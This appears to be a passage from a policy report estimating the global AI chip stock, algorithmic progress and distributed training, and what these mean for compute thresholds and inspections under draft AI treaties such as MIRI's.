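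The rule for which chips must be registered could matter more than a year of growth. Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100. By September 2025, makers had sold roughly 4.9 million chips below that line, mainly Nvidia H20s, older TPUs and older Amazon chips. They made up a quarter of all the chips in Epoch's table but only about 5% of the computing power (own calculation). Leaving them out would save inspectors a lot of work but would leave about 900,000 H100-equivalents untracked, many of them in China.

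### What could slow production

Dean expected packaging and fast memory, rather than processor wafers, to be the bottlenecks until the end of 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of the wafers from TSMC's two most advanced production processes in 2023, so many more wafers could be shifted from other products. But AI chips already took up most of TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC had planned to multiply that packaging capacity by 1.6 each year, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of fast memory, projected similar growth in demand. Dean thought both industries would grow faster than this and double their output each year, but that chips would also become harder to make, which brought his estimate of annual growth back to a factor of about 1.65.

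The evidence since then fits his account. AI chips took up nearly all of the world's packaging capacity and fast memory in 2025, and by May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory's share of the cost doesn't prove a shortage, since newer chips also carry more memory, but watching the few memory factories would help governments estimate how fast the stock could grow.

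Dean expected wafer supply to limit production after 2027, when AI chips would already be using a large share of wafers. Production would then grow only about 1.25 times a year. If chips still improved 1.35 times a year, the computing power made each year would grow about 1.7 times (own calculation).

Money may run short sooner. Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and to consume most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Those companies had been increasing their spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch estimates that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates would multiply sales of computing power by about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches their growth since 2024. If spending stopped growing, sales would probably still grow by about half each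 year.

Some forecasters expect spending to slow. The market research firm IDC put global investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025 and expected it to pass $1 trillion by 2029, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. IDC must be counting less than Epoch does, because its 2025 total is much lower. But its forecast implies growth of about 33% a year, which would let sales of computing power double each year (own calculation, using Epoch's figure for price).

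Electricity supply and buildings take longer to expand than chip orders. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will be running in late 2028 should already be under construction or in detailed planning. If the sites on Epoch's September list reached their planned 64 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and kept their 44% share of the world total, that total would be about 145 million (own calculation). Owners will surely announce more sites before then.

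### How long chips last

Epoch AI's totals still include worn-out chips, and it notes that exact lifetimes are controversial. If chips last three to six years, owners retire roughly 17% to 33% of them each year (own calculation).

While production grows quickly, chip lifetimes have little effect on the size of the stock. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, retiring a fifth of all chips every year would leave the stock after three years only about 12% smaller than retiring none (own calculation). If a cap stopped production, chip lifetimes alone would determine how fast the stock shrank.

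Owners also scrap working chips to free up power and floor space for faster ones. If nobody could buy new chips, owners would run old ones until they broke. A retirement rate measured in a booming market is therefore probably too high for a period without chip production.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below start at the end of September 2026 and are this report's own calculations. They assume:

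- a starting stock of 35 million H100-equivalents, near the middle of the earlier estimate of 32 to 39 million;
- about 30 million physical chips, from Epoch's 19 million a year earlier, less the Trainium2 correction, plus 11 million sold since;
- sales over the previous 12 months of 19 million H100-equivalents and 11 million chips;
- retirement of 20% of the existing chips each year, equivalent to an average life of five years.

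The number of chips is the weakest input. Epoch's table stops in late 2025, and the 11 million is an assumption that sales rose somewhat from roughly 9.5 million the year before. The starting stock counts chips sold, including some that owners have not yet installed and a few they have already thrown away.

In the "growing" scenario, the computing power of yearly sales rises 2.5 times and the number of chips rises 1.3 times. In the "flat" scenario, makers sell the same chips in the same quantities every year. In the last scenario, they sell none. All figures are in millions.

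| | Growing: chips | Growing: H100-equivalents | Flat: chips | Flat: H100-equivalents | No production: chips | No production: H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 1 year | 38 | 76 | 35 | 47 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 years | 64 | 440 | 42 | 64 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 years | 107 | 2,700 | 47 | 75 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 years | 390 | 270,000 | 52 | 89 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

#### When the growing scenario stops being credible

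The growing scenario is a reasonable guide for about two years and a poor one after that. Three rough checks point the same way.

The average new chip would have to equal 6.4 H100s by the second year, close to what Dean expected of Rubin, and 12 by the third. If chips did not improve that fast, makers would have to sell many more to maintain the growth in computing power, and the register would be longer than the table shows.

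Electricity would become a problem next. Suppose chips need 1,060 watts per H100-equivalent today and become 1.34 times more efficient each year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for large AI systems. The stock would then need about 190 gigawatts after three years and about 670 gigawatts after five. The five-year figure is half the total generating capacity Dean projected for the United States. After ten years, the stock would need 11 times that total.

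Spending would have to grow by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass $13 trillion after five years, about 13% of what the world now produces. After ten years it would exceed the world's current annual output. Epoch's researchers likewise conclude that recent growth can't continue without a transformation of the economy.

Slower growth seems more plausible. If sales grew by a factor of 2.5 in the first year and 1.7 a year afterwards, as Dean's view of wafer limits implies, the stock would be about 250 million H100-equivalents after three years and 730 million after five, which is still a twentyfold increase in five years. The five-year figure is only an illustration.

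#### What flat production would mean

Under a limit on the number of chips, computing power would still grow if designers kept improving them. The flat scenario assumes that each new chip stays at about 1.7 H100-equivalents. If makers sold the same number each year but each year's chips were 1.35 times as fast as the last, the stock would reach about 205 million H100-equivalents after five years, nearly three times the figure in the table, with the same number of chips on the register.

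Inspectors would also have to track turnover. In the first year of the flat scenario, owners would add 11 million chips and retire 6 million, so the register would change 17 million times even though the total rose by only 5 million. Each retirement would need some proof that the owner had destroyed the chip rather than hidden it.

#### What would remain after production stopped

With no production, the stock would shrink by a fifth each year, leaving 3.8 million H100-equivalents after a decade. That is enough for about 235,000 sets of 16, the size threshold in MIRI's draft. If owners took better care of chips they could not replace and retired only 10% a year, about 12 million would remain.

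Hidden chips would also wear out, but too slowly to make them harmless. If someone had a million undeclared H100-equivalents when production stopped, and 20% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 107,000 would still work ten years later. That is more than 3,000 times the 32 needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Spare chips kept switched off would probably last longer.

### How a cap would change the growth rate

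A cap on training would reduce demand for chips, but the stock's total computing power would not shrink unless sales of computing power fell by more than about 63%. Owners have a stock of 35 million H100-equivalents and bought 19 million in the past year. If they retire 20% of the stock each year, they need to buy only 7 million a year to replace what they retire. The number of chips would start to fall sooner, after a drop in sales of about 45%, because the chips that owners retire are slower than the ones they buy (own calculations).

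The direct effect of a training cap would probably be smaller than either. The five largest AI developers used less than half of the chips running at the end of 2025. Dean expected that in 2027 a leading company would use about 20% of its computing power for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating training data. If a cap stopped all three at all five companies, it would remove at most about 38% of the world's demand (own calculation). That estimate is high because a ban at 10^27 FLOP would still allow most experiments.

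The indirect effect could be much larger, because investors pay for many new data centers in the expectation that better models will bring in more revenue, and a cap would undercut that expectation. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been buying computing power faster than the industry as a whole. In one illustration by Epoch's researchers, the two companies' share of the world's computing power grows from 20% to about 80% within five years. A later cap would therefore affect a larger share of chip demand.

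Demand for running existing models, however, would push the stock of chips up. Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for model output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch's newest figures show the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power in general, so the industry is already building for this work. Companies that could no longer train large models would probably use or rent out much of their hardware to run the models they had. Most of those chips could still train models, so inspectors would have to keep them on the register.

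Announcing a cap might even increase sales for a while. Buyers who expected a limit on production, or a ban on unregistered purchases, would have reason to order early. The starting stock would then be larger than negotiators had planned for.

### New makers

More companies are designing AI chips. By June 2026, Broadcom had committed to supply 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029, and 3 gigawatts of chips to Meta by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Two other customers were due to receive their first chips in late 2026. By September, Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip and had arranged financing partners for more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At the efficiency of Nvidia's recent chips, 20 gigawatts would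 be about 19 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the world had bought by the end of 2025 (own calculation, ignoring cooling).

These companies would add new chip types to a register, but inspectors would have few new factories to watch. An inspector at TSMC's factories would probably see OpenAI's chips along with Google's and Nvidia's.

China is building a separate supply chain. Dean expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to increase production of AI chips that were about three years behind Nvidia's. By Epoch's rough estimates, Huawei sold 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The total computing power of the chips it sold each year rose from 180,000 to 530,000 H100-equivalents, about as fast as the world's sales grew. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei still accounted for only about 3% of the computing power sold by the five largest makers (132,000 of 4.5 million H100-equivalents),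 according to a chart in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

Chinese companies' holdings have grown more slowly than the world total. The *New York Times* put them at about 244,000 H100-equivalents in early 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, so they grew about 2.2-fold a year. American export rules probably explain much of the slower growth and give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

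A small supplier outside the agreement would matter most if everyone else stopped. If all other makers halted production and Huawei kept selling at its 2025 rate without improving its chips, then after ten years 2.4 million of the world's 6.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly two-fifths, would be Huawei chips made after the halt (own calculation, with the same 20% retirement rate). Huawei's yearly output would be enough for 33,000 new sets of 16 H100-equivalents, so if a halt left out China's factories, inspectors would have to look for new chips there every year.

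## How far would the threshold have to fall, and what would that do to the count?

A fixed size threshold protects less each year, even if nobody makes another chip, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. This is called algorithmic progress. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s a year to train, and better methods cut that requirement to a third every year, about 1,100 would be enough two years later. Scher and Thiergart use nearly the same example and conclude that inspectors must either widen their monitoring over time or monitor a great deal from the start.

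How quickly the threshold would have to fall depends on the rate of progress, and nobody knows that rate well.

### How fast the requirement falls

MIRI's draft treaty relies on an estimate of about three times a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their starting point was a known pattern in which a model's error shrinks as its size N and its training data D grow:

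error = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then gave N and D multipliers that grow exponentially with time, so a model from 2023 counts as if it were larger and had read more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two multipliers together measure how much computing power better methods save. The computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 (own calculation). The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

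One of the paper's authors has since become less sure of its estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter, he uses updated data to give a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. He also accepts a critic's objection that the paper treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make growth up to nine times slower, or make it faster.

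Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated six times a year by a different route. They combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single ability score C, and related it to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

The parameter k measures how much ability rises with extra computing power, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing power needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the computing power needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

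The weak point is k, the yearly rate of progress. The researchers could measure it only within families of models that share the same methods and data, and they had three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The estimate is 4 times a year for the Llama 2 models and 20 for the Llama 3.1 models. Across the three families, the error ranges run from no progress to 50 times a year. When the researchers looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

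#### Catching up with an existing model

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, instead measured how quickly other developers can match an ability that some model already has. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line through them. The training compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data.

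The individual lines range from 2 times a year to 30,000. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the result by setting the starting point too high. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but kept others. Developers may train newer models to do well on the tests themselves, and newer reasoning models do more computing while they answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it would in a fair comparison.

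A simple comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models supports a high rate. The later model, released about seven and a half months after the earlier one, did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year (own calculation).

Scher's overall estimate is about 20 times a year, which is lower than his headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher expected someone to reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. The commenter forecast 3 × 10^23, less than twice Scher's figure. Both forecasts are below the 10^24 FLOP threshold above which MIRI's draft would ban training. If they are right, a developer could have matched one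 of the best open models of 2025 within a year without breaking the ban.

From all these estimates, the newsletter's author guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, still quotes two lower figures, a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold from a study of prices. But the price study measured the cost of running models, and a treaty that limits training has to be based on the cost of training them.

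#### Which rate matters for a cap

Catching up is faster partly because developers can train a smaller model on the answers of the one they are chasing, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

The right rate depends on whether a dangerous model already exists when a treaty starts. If governments stop training before anyone has built one, there is nothing to copy, and the slower estimates of 3 to 10 times a year are the better guide. If one already exists, especially one that outsiders can download or query freely, the faster estimates apply. The choice of rate makes a large difference after only a year or two.

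### What a falling threshold does to the number of sites

The table starts with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents and lowers it at four rates. The slowest, a factor of 1.5 a year, is the bottom of the updated range for the 2024 estimate. The number of sites comes from the earlier illustration, in which the smaller owners outside China spread their 3.36 million H100-equivalents evenly over sites of different sizes. The "at most" figures assume that every site is exactly at the threshold. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations and assume that the stock of chips stays at its level at the end of 2025.

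| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Threshold after 2 years | Sites above it | Threshold after 5 years | Sites above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | about 35, at most 340 | 10,000 | about 35, at most 340 |
| 1.5 times | 4,400 | about 80, at most 760 | 1,300 | about 290, at most 2,600 |
| 3 times | 1,100 | about 340, at most 3,000 | 41 | about 9,300, at most 82,000 |
| 6 times | 280 | about 1,400, at most 12,000 | 1.3 | nearly every AI chip |
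| 20 times | 25 | about 15,000, at most 134,000 | less than one chip | every AI chip |

Including Chinese owners would raise the "at most" figures by about a third. The largest companies' sites, which include most of the 39 known sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, would also have to be added.

If the threshold fell to a third of its level each year, inspectors would start with a list of sites that researchers can mostly find from public sources. After two years, they would need a list of sites above about 1,000 H100-equivalents, which nobody has compiled. After five years, they would be looking for sites as small as 41 H100-equivalents, well below the size at which satellite images or power records help.

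Most of that growth comes late. In the illustration, the count triples each year, from about 35 sites at the start to 110, 340, 1,000, 3,100 and 9,300 at the end of years one to five. Two-thirds of the final total would come into scope in the fifth year. A monitoring body that was coping well after two years would have to track 27 times as many sites three years later.

Uncertainty about the rate affects the count far more than uncertainty about how chips are spread over sites. After two years, a rate of 20 times a year gives a count about 180 times as high as a rate of 1.5 times a year. Assuming the worst about site sizes raises any one count about ninefold.

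#### Adding the growth of the stock

The stock will also change while the threshold falls. The previous section's scenarios start at 35 million H100-equivalents and reach 75 million after five years of flat sales, or 11 million if production stops. Assuming that the smaller owners keep their share, and that the requirement falls three times a year, the illustration gives (own calculation):

- about 60 sites above 10,000 at the start;
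- about 35,000 sites above 41 after five years of flat sales;
- about 5,000 sites above 41 after five years with no production.

Even if chip production stopped completely, inspectors would end up with about 85 times as many sites as they began with, because chips wear out too slowly to offset the improvement in methods.

The sites would also look less and less like data centers. If Nvidia's Rubin chip is as fast as Dean expected, 41 H100-equivalents would be seven chips, fewer than the eight Nvidia has usually put in one server.

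#### What happens to MIRI's limits

The MIRI draft starts with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so much of the searching would come at the beginning. A threshold of 10,000 would take nearly six years to reach 16 if it fell by a factor of three each year, and just over two years if it fell by a factor of 20 each year (own calculation). But 16 does not stay low enough either. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days after two years of progress, and in three days after five. The draft allows governments to lower the threshold to 8 chips, which would offset less than eight months of progress at that rate.

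The training limits lose their margin in the same way. MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the level of 10^22 below which nobody checks. If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model threefold each year, then after about four years a model that now needs a banned run would need only an unmonitored one. At 20-fold a year, this would take about a year and a half (own calculation). *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan have the same hundredfold gap, between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

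If the treaty took effect one or two years after MIRI's researchers wrote it, and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit would match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. If methods became 20 times as efficient each year, it would match a run of 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation). MIRI's post on the thresholds notes that newer data pointed to a rate faster than threefold, so the thresholds may need to change before anyone signs.

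### Staying ahead and staying safe

Better methods also help the developers with the most chips. Suppose one company trains on 100,000 H100s and another on 1,000, and both adopt a method that triples efficiency. Each can now train a model that was out of its reach, but the larger company still has a hundred times as much computing power. Scher and Thiergart call this the "performance effect", a term from earlier work on compute. Developers with the most computing power tend to keep the most capable models if the better methods are available to everyone.

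This helps a treaty that aims to oversee the most capable models at any given time, because governments can concentrate on the organizations with the most chips, which remain few. A treaty that aims to keep everyone from some fixed ability, such as designing a new pathogen, gains only a delay. In the example, the smaller company matches what the larger one can do today after about four years at a rate of three times a year, or after a year and a half at 20 times (own calculation).

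MIRI's treaty has a fixed ability, superintelligence, as its target, so the performance effect gives its drafters little comfort.

Developers who obeyed a cap would all stop at the same limit, and a cheat would need few chips to pass them. With 3,200 hidden H100s, a group could use a hundred times as much compute in one year as the largest training run MIRI's cap would allow (own calculation). Inspectors could not find such a group by watching the biggest known sites.

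#### How many models would pass a fixed limit

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers will release above various fixed amounts of training compute. They left out algorithmic progress, so their counts rise only because developers use more computing power. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release, and that developers divide this share among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

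The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges.

| Training compute above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

A threshold that instead moves with the frontier would capture about the same number of models each year. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, although the 90% range is roughly 6 to 35. This is how the performance effect translates into workload for a regulator interested only in the leaders.

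When Kumar and Manning applied their forecasting method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. But they used a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so their median forecasts are probably too low, especially for limits far below the frontier. They give no forecast for MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, where the undercount would be worse.

A limit that falls to keep up with better methods would catch many more models. If it falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 would be near 10^26 at the end of 2026 and near 10^25 at the end of 2028. Based on the table, it would catch 24 models at the first of those later dates and 165 at the second, compared with 2 and 27 for a limit that stays at 10^27 (own calculation).

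These forecasts assume no ban and count models rather than sites, and one data center can train many models, so they are most useful as a contrast to the site illustration. Over four years, the number of models above a fixed 10^25 FLOP rises about sevenfold, while in the site illustration a threshold that falls threefold each year multiplies the number of sites by about 90.

### Would a ban on research slow the fall?

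These calculations all assume that methods keep improving under a treaty. Scher and colleagues want to prevent that improvement. Their draft would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Governments could also change the thresholds after the treaty took effect. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The draft requires few parties to agree to a change so that the parties can act quickly.

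MIRI says inspectors would probably check monitored runs against a "whitelist" of methods that predate the treaty and flag any run that used something newer. These inspections wouldn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP or chips that nobody monitors. MIRI's researchers admit they are gambling that secret research will never make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. It needs people, ideas and some computing power, and a finished idea can fit in a short paper or a conversation. Scher lists several reasons why followers catch up quickly, including that the first success shows that something is possible and that the methods sometimes spread. Scher and Thiergart add that AI systems may automate research relatively early, which would speed it up.

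#### How much progress needs large experiments

If new methods come only from very large experiments, a cap on computing power would slow algorithmic progress by itself, and the ban on research would be less necessary. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

The best support comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained older and newer kinds of models at various small scales and compared how much computing power each needed for the same result. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress over a decade could be only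 about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from one old idea that yields larger gains as developers train larger models. A cap would stop the scaling and therefore that part of the gains. The account also suggests that the compute needed for a given ability would fall more slowly as it reached smaller scales. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than 10^18 FLOP and extended the results by about five orders of magnitude. Even 41 H100s perform over 10^24 FLOP in a year (own calculation), so the experiments are weak evidence of how fast progress would be near the thresholds in these treaties. Anyone who trains at 10^24 FLOP can also already use Transformers and get the gains from them, and every whitelist would include them.

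Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reports something similar. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes him as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers who can't test ideas at full size may not find out which ones work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, however, examined the computing power researchers had used to develop 36 innovations and found that a limit of eight H100s could still have allowed about half of them. A cap alone would therefore do little to slow research. The newsletter's author also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. That work could continue under a cap, because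 the treaty would leave existing models in use and an inspector would have trouble telling whether a model was writing training data or answering customers.

The newsletter's author leans towards thinking that limits on computing power would slow progress considerably, even if AI systems took over AI research. He still gives about a 15% chance that, in that case, there would be a gain of five orders of magnitude in a single year, which would lower a 10,000-chip threshold to a tenth of a chip.

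A research ban would have to work very well to keep a low threshold meaningful. If training efficiency triples each year, the time that sixteen H100s need to train an equally capable model halves in less than eight months. If a ban cut progress to 1.5 times a year, the halving would take about 20 months, and at 1.1 times a year, a little over seven years (own calculation). No published estimate of the rate has a central value near 1.1, and no government has tried to hold a field of research to such a low rate.

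## Would small clusters and consumer graphics cards have to be counted?

A size threshold is based on the assumption that a developer needs a large cluster in one place. Distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model over ordinary networks, weakens that assumption. If 20 sites of 5,000 chips can do much of the work of one site of 100,000, inspectors who look only at buildings with more than 10,000 chips will miss all 20. Gaming computers are the smallest machines that could take part, and the counts so far have left them out.

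### How separate sites train one model

In an ordinary data center, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of text. Each group calculates small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups then combine their changes and repeat these steps several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

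Home internet connections are far too slow for training large models across many computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Researchers get around the problem by exchanging data less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. That cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Developers also compress the data they send.

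The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one group of chips to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, according to Epoch AI. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

loss factor for n sites = 1.5^(log n ÷ log 8) ≈ n^0.2

For 20 sites the factor is about 1.8, so 20 sites of 5,000 chips would match about 56,000 chips in one place (own calculation). For 10,000 sites, Epoch gets a factor of 6 but calls this a naive extrapolation.

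Another method splits the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next machine. This lets machines with little memory take part, but they have to exchange results constantly.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a developer who spreads training over several clusters and a community that pools its members' hardware, two cases that policy debates often confuse. They warn that these trends make it easier to split up computing to avoid rules, and harder to detect a training run or shut it down.

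#### Companies that split training openly

Large developers have ordinary reasons to train across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link separate data centers into one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

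Reliability is another reason to divide training among groups of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each broke down about once a year. The chips did useful work 40% of the time when they all ran in lockstep, and 86% of the time when they were divided into 16 loosely connected groups.

Google DeepMind (2026) has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way, across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is well below the 25 gigabits per second at which MIRI's draft treaty treats separate sites as one cluster. The four sites would count as one cluster only under the draft's broader condition, that chips are "networked to perform workloads together". Inspectors can't establish that by measuring the links, and would need to know what the chips were doing.

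### What people have trained over the internet

The table lists the main attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads. Figures marked with an asterisk are this report's own estimates, based on the rule that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware at one time | Training compute | Reported efficiency |
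|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 servers | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | No figure | 3 × 10^23 FLOP* | No figure |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 groups on average, each with at least 8 B200s | 5 × 10^23 FLOP* | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 105 machines | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power |
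| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10^20 FLOP* | About 65% of data-center speed |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The 94.5% for Covenant-72B is the share of time that the chips spent computing, since each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. It doesn't include any loss of quality from combining results less often.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. It scored slightly lower than Llama 2 on some other tests (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is far behind the best models of 2026. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, so all of them would have had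 to register under MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it is not a finished model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls it a demonstration that the system can run. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days because of the cost. The run used single A100s at five American sites. Cruz criticizes Covenant-72B's hardware requirement because almost nobody can meet it.

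Pluralis-8B is the most relevant case for gaming cards. In May and June 2026, the company Pluralis Research opened the model's training run to anyone with a suitable graphics card. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and 55% of them used Nvidia's RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Agora* that the model learned almost as well as in a comparison run at a single site, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

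The run depended less on home computers than it may seem. Pluralis supplied about 44 of the 105 machines working at any one time (own calculation). A typical outside machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer has, so many of the outside machines were probably servers fitted with consumer cards.

The run used about three times the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring training, yet most of the outside machines contributed only one card each, far below any proposed size threshold. Another run, Covenant-72B, used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft would ban training.

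#### How far it could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary ones. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading developers' runs. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, mainly because the groups involved would struggle to gather enough chips.

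That is reassuring for a treaty that covers only the most capable models, but much less so for one with a low fixed limit. At 20-fold growth, runs would go from Covenant-72B's size to 10^24 FLOP in about three months (own calculation). Epoch AI concludes that these projects limit the size of models regulators can control if enforcement depends on finding large data centers.

### MIRI's memory rule

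MIRI's draft originally defined clusters by computing speed alone, though it already forbade distributed training across hidden sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) warns that this ban could be hard to enforce, because an evader could keep thousands of chips at sites that each fall below the registration limit, and anyone caught with one site could deny doing anything prohibited.

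MIRI built a simulator that estimates how well such a network would train by extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. MIRI then added a second limit to its definition of a covered cluster, which now also includes any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

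The memory limit matters because older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 A100s equal the speed of 16 H100s, but 16 A100s with 80 gigabytes each have the same memory. The roughly 0.75 to 1.1 million A100s that Nvidia sold in the year to January 2023 would make up 15,000 to 22,000 sets at the speed limit, but 47,000 to 69,000 at the memory limit (own calculation). The rule therefore closes a gap by covering more small sites, which inspectors would have to find.

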